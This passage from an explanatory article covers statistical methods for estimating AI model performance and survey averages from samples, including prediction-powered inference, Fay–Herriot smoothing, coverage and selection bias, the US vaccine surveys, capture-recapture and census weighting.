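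$$\gamma_i z_i+(1-\gamma_i)\,r_i,\qquad \gamma_i=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+d_i}.$$

Suppose a category's own estimate is 0.30, the regression gives 0.50 and $\sigma$ is 0.05. If the category's own estimate has a standard error of 0.10, $\gamma$ is 0.2 and the smoothed estimate is 0.46. If the standard error is 0.02, $\gamma$ is about 0.86 and the smoothed estimate is 0.33. Smoothing reduces noise but adds some bias, so if a category with few sampled questions really is unusual, the smoothed estimate hides part of the difference.

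Kawano and colleagues propose prediction-powered smoothing, which smooths the regression estimates instead of the weighted ones. In a further version, categories of the same type, such as two kinds of maths problem, affect each other's estimates more than unrelated categories do.

### Results on a benchmark and on rated conversations

Kawano and colleagues compared the methods on data whose true averages they already knew. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, has results for 9,324 questions in 34 task types. The researchers drew a tenth of the results for Microsoft's phi-4, about 27 per task type, and estimated the model's accuracy on each type. They repeated this 100 times.

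The comparison covered three sources of predictions: an earlier maths model's answers, a small general model's answers, and the share of earlier models that got each question right. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) in percentage points.

| Method | Maths model | Small general model | Past difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Horvitz–Thompson weighting | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
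| Prediction-powered inference | 10.6 | 10.5 | 7.4 |
| Regression version | 8.0 | 8.2 | 7.4 |
| Fay–Herriot smoothing of the weighted estimates | 7.8 | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| Prediction-powered smoothing | 7.5 | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| The same, with related task types grouped | 7.2 | 7.0 | 5.9 |

Prediction-powered inference did worse than plain weighting when the predictions were weak. When they were good, the best method had an error of 5.9 points, close to the 5.6 points that plain weighting achieved with twice as many questions. Every method's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 93 to 95% of the time.

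Most of the benefit came from the average prediction for each category, and pulling the categories towards a common average helped very little. The maths model and the small general model were about equally good at predicting phi-4's results on single questions (correlations of 0.31 and 0.33), but the general model's category averages were much more useful. So how well a source predicts results on single questions is a poor guide to how much it will help with categories.

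The other dataset, PRISM, comes from a research project but stands in for the traffic of a deployed service. It has 68,371 answers from 21 language models, and the person who received each answer rated it from 1 to 100. The researchers estimated average satisfaction in 63 categories, one for each combination of model and type of conversation. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, predicted all the ratings for about six dollars.

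With a tenth of the ratings, plain weighting had a typical error of 2.5 points. Smoothing with GPT-5-nano's predictions lowered it to 2.3, or to 1.9 when related categories were grouped. Also using three simple facts about each answer in the smoothing lowered it to 1.5 without grouping. One of these facts was whether the person had preferred that answer to the alternatives, which is closely tied to the rating. Chosen answers averaged 81.7 and the others 54.1. A service that shows each user only one answer wouldn't have this information.

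A developer with a real sample doesn't know the true averages, so they need another way to choose a method. Kawano and colleagues fit each method on four fifths of the sample, compare it with the weighted estimate from the remaining fifth, and subtract the error from sampling noise. The chosen methods had an error of 1.54 points, and the procedure overstated that error by only 7%. Ordinary cross-validation, which leaves out the subtraction, led to equally good choices, but its error estimates were four times the true error.

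Random sampling also compares well with small sets of hand-picked or model-picked questions, such as the ten-question versions of safety benchmarks. Kawano and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Zhang and colleagues examined methods that predict a full score from selected questions. None of these methods consistently beat the average of a random subset when the new model was more accurate than the models used to develop the method.

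### What the list leaves out

All of these formulas add up results or predictions for questions on the list, so they correct only for differences between the questions the tester ran and the full list. A kind of question that is absent from the list gets no weight, however good the predictions are. In the invented example, 0.50 estimates the score on the 1,000 listed questions. If the list omits part of the subject, neither the adjustment nor running all 1,000 questions would reduce the resulting coverage bias.

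Sarig and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to learn about North America but surveys only people in the United States. Even with a lot of auxiliary data, that person probably can't adjust the sample to represent Canada.

Smoothing can go slightly further, because the regression gives an estimate even for a category in which nobody has run a question, as long as someone has already listed the category and has auxiliary data about it. Kawano and colleagues say it is still unclear when such estimates are reliable.

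### Samples that aren't random

The estimates can also be wrong for the listed units if the sample isn't random. In a deployed service, a conversation often reaches a human grader because a user complained or a filter flagged it. Kawano and colleagues imitated this with PRISM. They made answers that people had rejected about twice as likely to be sampled as answers people had chosen, then treated the sample as random. Larger samples did not remove the bias, and the 95% intervals contained the true average much less than 95% of the time.

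Prediction-powered inference doesn't correct for a biased sample, because it estimates the size of the prediction errors from that same sample. GPT-5-nano's predictions differed by only about 5 points between chosen and rejected answers, while people's ratings differed by about 28, so the predictions gave little sign that the sample contained too many rejected answers.

More labels also fail to help when a researcher compares two groups but applies the same correction to both. Mozer considers a randomised trial in which a machine learning model scores the participants' essays. Let $\delta_1$ be the average amount by which the true scores exceed the predicted ones in the treated group, and $\delta_0$ the same amount in the untreated group. A single correction cancels when the researcher subtracts one group's average from the other's, which leaves a bias of

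$$\delta_0-\delta_1 .$$

If the model underrates the treated group's essays by half a point and scores the others correctly, the researcher will underestimate the effect by half a point, no matter how many essays people grade by hand.

### The American vaccine surveys

Surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in the United States had the same problem on a much larger scale. In *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared three of these surveys with counts of first doses compiled by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

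| Survey | Typical number of replies | Sampling frame | Error by mid-May 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | Active Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | Households for which the Census Bureau had a phone number or email address | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | A panel recruited by post, with internet access provided where needed | 4.2 points |

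The smallest survey was the most accurate, and its 95% intervals contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves. The Facebook survey's intervals were so narrow that they had essentially no chance of containing that figure.

Bradley and colleagues split the error of an unweighted average into three parts:

$$\bar Y_n-\bar Y_N=\rho\times\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}}\times\sigma$$

The left side is the average answer among the $n$ people who replied minus the average in the population of $N$. On the right, $\rho$ is the correlation between a person's answer and whether the data include it. The square root depends on the sample's size relative to the population's, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the answers in the population.

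In a random sample, $\rho$ is very close to zero. With 250,000 replies from roughly 255 million American adults, the square root is about 32, and $\sigma$ is about 0.5 when half of the adults have had a dose. A correlation of only 0.01 then produces an error of 0.01 × 32 × 0.5, or 16 percentage points. In the biased PRISM sample, the correlation had a magnitude of 0.029 when a twentieth of the answers had labels, which gives an error of about an eighth of a standard deviation.

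Bradley and colleagues calculated that in April 2021 the Facebook survey, with 250,000 replies a week, was only as accurate as a random sample of fewer than ten people. A random sample of nine would have a standard error of about 0.5/√9, or 17 percentage points, which is as large as the survey's error.

The formula measures the total bias but doesn't separate its causes, since $\rho$ combines gaps in the frame with the effects of selection and nonresponse. The Facebook survey's weights did not adjust for education, and people who had not gone beyond high school made up 21% of its weighted sample but 39% of adults. The Census Bureau's survey did adjust for education and race but was still off by 14 points. Its respondents were presumably more likely to be vaccinated than other people of the same education and race.

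The organisers of the Facebook survey said they meant it for comparisons over time and between groups, not for exact levels. But the errors in both large surveys grew from a few points in January, so both overstated the rise in vaccination. In March, the Facebook survey's ranking of the states also correlated only weakly with the CDC's (a rank correlation of 0.31), though this improved to 0.78 by May.

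Bradley and colleagues could calculate $\rho$ only because the CDC figure gave them the true average. They also checked how their results would change if that figure were off by 5 or 10%.

### Information from outside the frame

To correct for units missing from a frame, statisticians need information that doesn't come from it. One source is a second list. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes the same technique, capture and recapture, for software flaws. One team looks for flaws in the code but leaves them unfixed, and another team then searches the same code. If the teams find $n_1$ and $n_2$ flaws, and $m$ flaws are on both lists, the estimated total is

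$$\hat N=\frac{n_1n_2}{m}.$$

Suppose the first team finds 50 flaws and the second finds 40, with 20 in common. The second team found 40% of the flaws the first team found. If it also found 40% of all the flaws, there are 40/0.4 = 100 in total, and the two teams together have found 70 of them.

This works only if the two searches are independent. Teams with similar training may find the same easy flaws and overlook the same hard ones. If both teams found the same 32 flaws, the estimate would be about 62, only slightly more than the 58 they had found between them, even if the true total were still 100.

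After its 2023 census, Uruguay's statistics office used a second list and calibrated to known totals. Ferreira and Goyeneche (2026), in *Weighting a Census as a Non-Probability Sample*, report that the census missed an estimated 10.3% of the population, up from 4.07% in 2011. A follow-up survey showed that in Montevideo, the capital, the census missed about 18% of people in the poorest group and 3% in the richest.

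The office searched government records for people who had recently dealt with a public agency but were not in the census, and added about 350,000 of them. This corrected the total but not the statistics on living conditions, because the records gave only age, sex and approximate location. The records also had gaps. In some scattered rural areas, they implied that the census had missed less than 4% of people, while the follow-up survey and evidence from fieldwork suggested about 20%.

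To correct the other statistics, the office gave each participating household a weight. It first estimated the chance that the census had reached a household in each of about 4,500 small areas, then divided 1 by that chance. If the census missed a fifth of the households in an area, each household it reached there counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 households. The office based its estimates on people who had answered online, because a census worker still had to visit them and match their answers to a home. A low matching rate suggested that people in the area were hard to reach.

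The office then calibrated the weights, which means adjusting them as little as possible until they reproduce known totals:

$$\sum_i w_i\,x_i=X$$

Here $w_i$ is a person's weight, $x_i$ records their age, sex and region, and $X$ contains the totals from the census and the government records combined. If the weights in a group sum to 90,000 and the known total is 100,000, they have to rise by about 11% on average.

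These adjustments raised the estimated share of people in informal settlements from 4.5% to 5.5%, and the rural share from 4.1% to 5.0%. Another method filled in answers for absent households by copying them from similar households that had responded. This barely changed the results because the copied answers came from people the census had already reached.

The method assumes that, within a small area, the missed households resemble the ones that took part, apart from differences that age and sex explain. It also assumes that the online matching rate reflects how hard everyone was to reach, although internet access also affects it, and that the calibration totals are accurate. Combining the two steps gives some protection, because the estimates are still consistent if either the model of who took part or the model linking living conditions to age, sex and region is right, though they can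 be biased if both are wrong. Every step also starts from households that the census reached, so if it had reached nobody in an informal settlement, no weight could have produced an estimate of living conditions there.

### When no correction is available

Sometimes the right decision is not to adjust scores. Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, propose rules for companies that use language models to simulate customers. A simulated panel may have the wrong mix of customers, or its simulated customers may answer differently from real customers of the same kind. Reweighting can correct the mix if the panel includes enough of each kind of customer, but it can't correct the answers.

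To correct the estimates, a company needs real survey data that meet these conditions:

- It has a complete list of the people it invited, with auxiliary data and a simulated answer for each.
- It knows who replied and what they said.
- Among people with the same auxiliary data, whether someone replied doesn't depend on the answer they would have given.
- Everyone on the list had some chance of replying.

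If any of these is missing, the verdict is "correction unavailable", and the company should collect better data or abandon the estimate. For example, a company may be able to correct its estimates if it invites a random sample of its own customers, but not if it buys a ready-made panel of 200 similar people, because it doesn't know who declined to take part.

Tigre and Souto tested their method in simulations. When the conditions held and at least one of the method's two statistical models was right, the bias stayed below 0.03, although some of the 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% of the time. When a reply depended on the answer the person would have given, the bias was about 0.23 and the intervals almost never contained the true value. A company can't tell from a complete list of invitations which of these situations it is in, so it has to judge whether the third condition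 is plausible.

A correction to the overall average can also make some groups' estimates worse. Tigre and Souto cite a study in which prediction-powered correction for a whole population increased the bias for women by 58.5%.

### Estimates of what a model hasn't shown

Some researchers have estimated what a model knows or does beyond what they have observed. In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li and colleagues found that some rankings changed when they included the theorems and diseases they estimated a model knew but had not yet named. GPT-3.5 named 868 theorems, more than GPT-4o did, but its estimated total of 1,064 was lower than GPT-4o's. Models had already named between 19% (theorems, Gemini 1.5 Flash) and 100% (diseases, Qwen2.5-7B) of their estimated totals.

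Some of the estimated totals are hard to accept as measures of knowledge. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters had a total of 1,331 theorems, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much more capable model, had 201, probably because its answers were less varied. Clearer instructions and requests for longer lists raised the totals, so the method seems to estimate what a particular prompt would eventually produce, which may be far less than the model knows.

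Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, study failures instead of knowledge. They start from the Good–Turing estimate, under which the chance that the next session contains a new kind of failure is about $f_1/n$, where $f_1$ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once in $n$ sessions. With 30 such kinds in 1,000 sessions, the chance is about 3%. But a developer who checks this estimate repeatedly might stop testing when it happens to be low, so they derived an upper limit on the chance, valid however often the developer checks it.

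A test of the method used about 5,000 recorded sessions with coding agents, which contained 538 kinds of failure. The limit fell below 10% after an average of 3,045 sessions. When a cheaper, less reliable judge labelled most of the sessions, the method needed only 896 trusted labels but 8,943 sessions.

The guarantee applies to users' future tasks only if the test draws from the same mix of tasks. If the mix differs, the developer can weight each result by $P(x)/Q(x)$, where $P(x)$ is how common task $x$ is in real use and $Q(x)$ is how common it is in the test. This works only if the developer knows the ratio and the ratio has an upper limit. It has no upper limit if users will bring a task that the test never includes, because $Q(x)$ is then zero.

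Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, apply a related measure to wearable sensors and hospital records. They estimate that about 95% of real use in both falls in conditions with fewer than five examples in the data. This figure depends heavily on how finely one divides the conditions, because narrower categories contain fewer examples.

None of these studies deals with forget sets or dangerous capabilities, and there don't seem to be any published ones that do.
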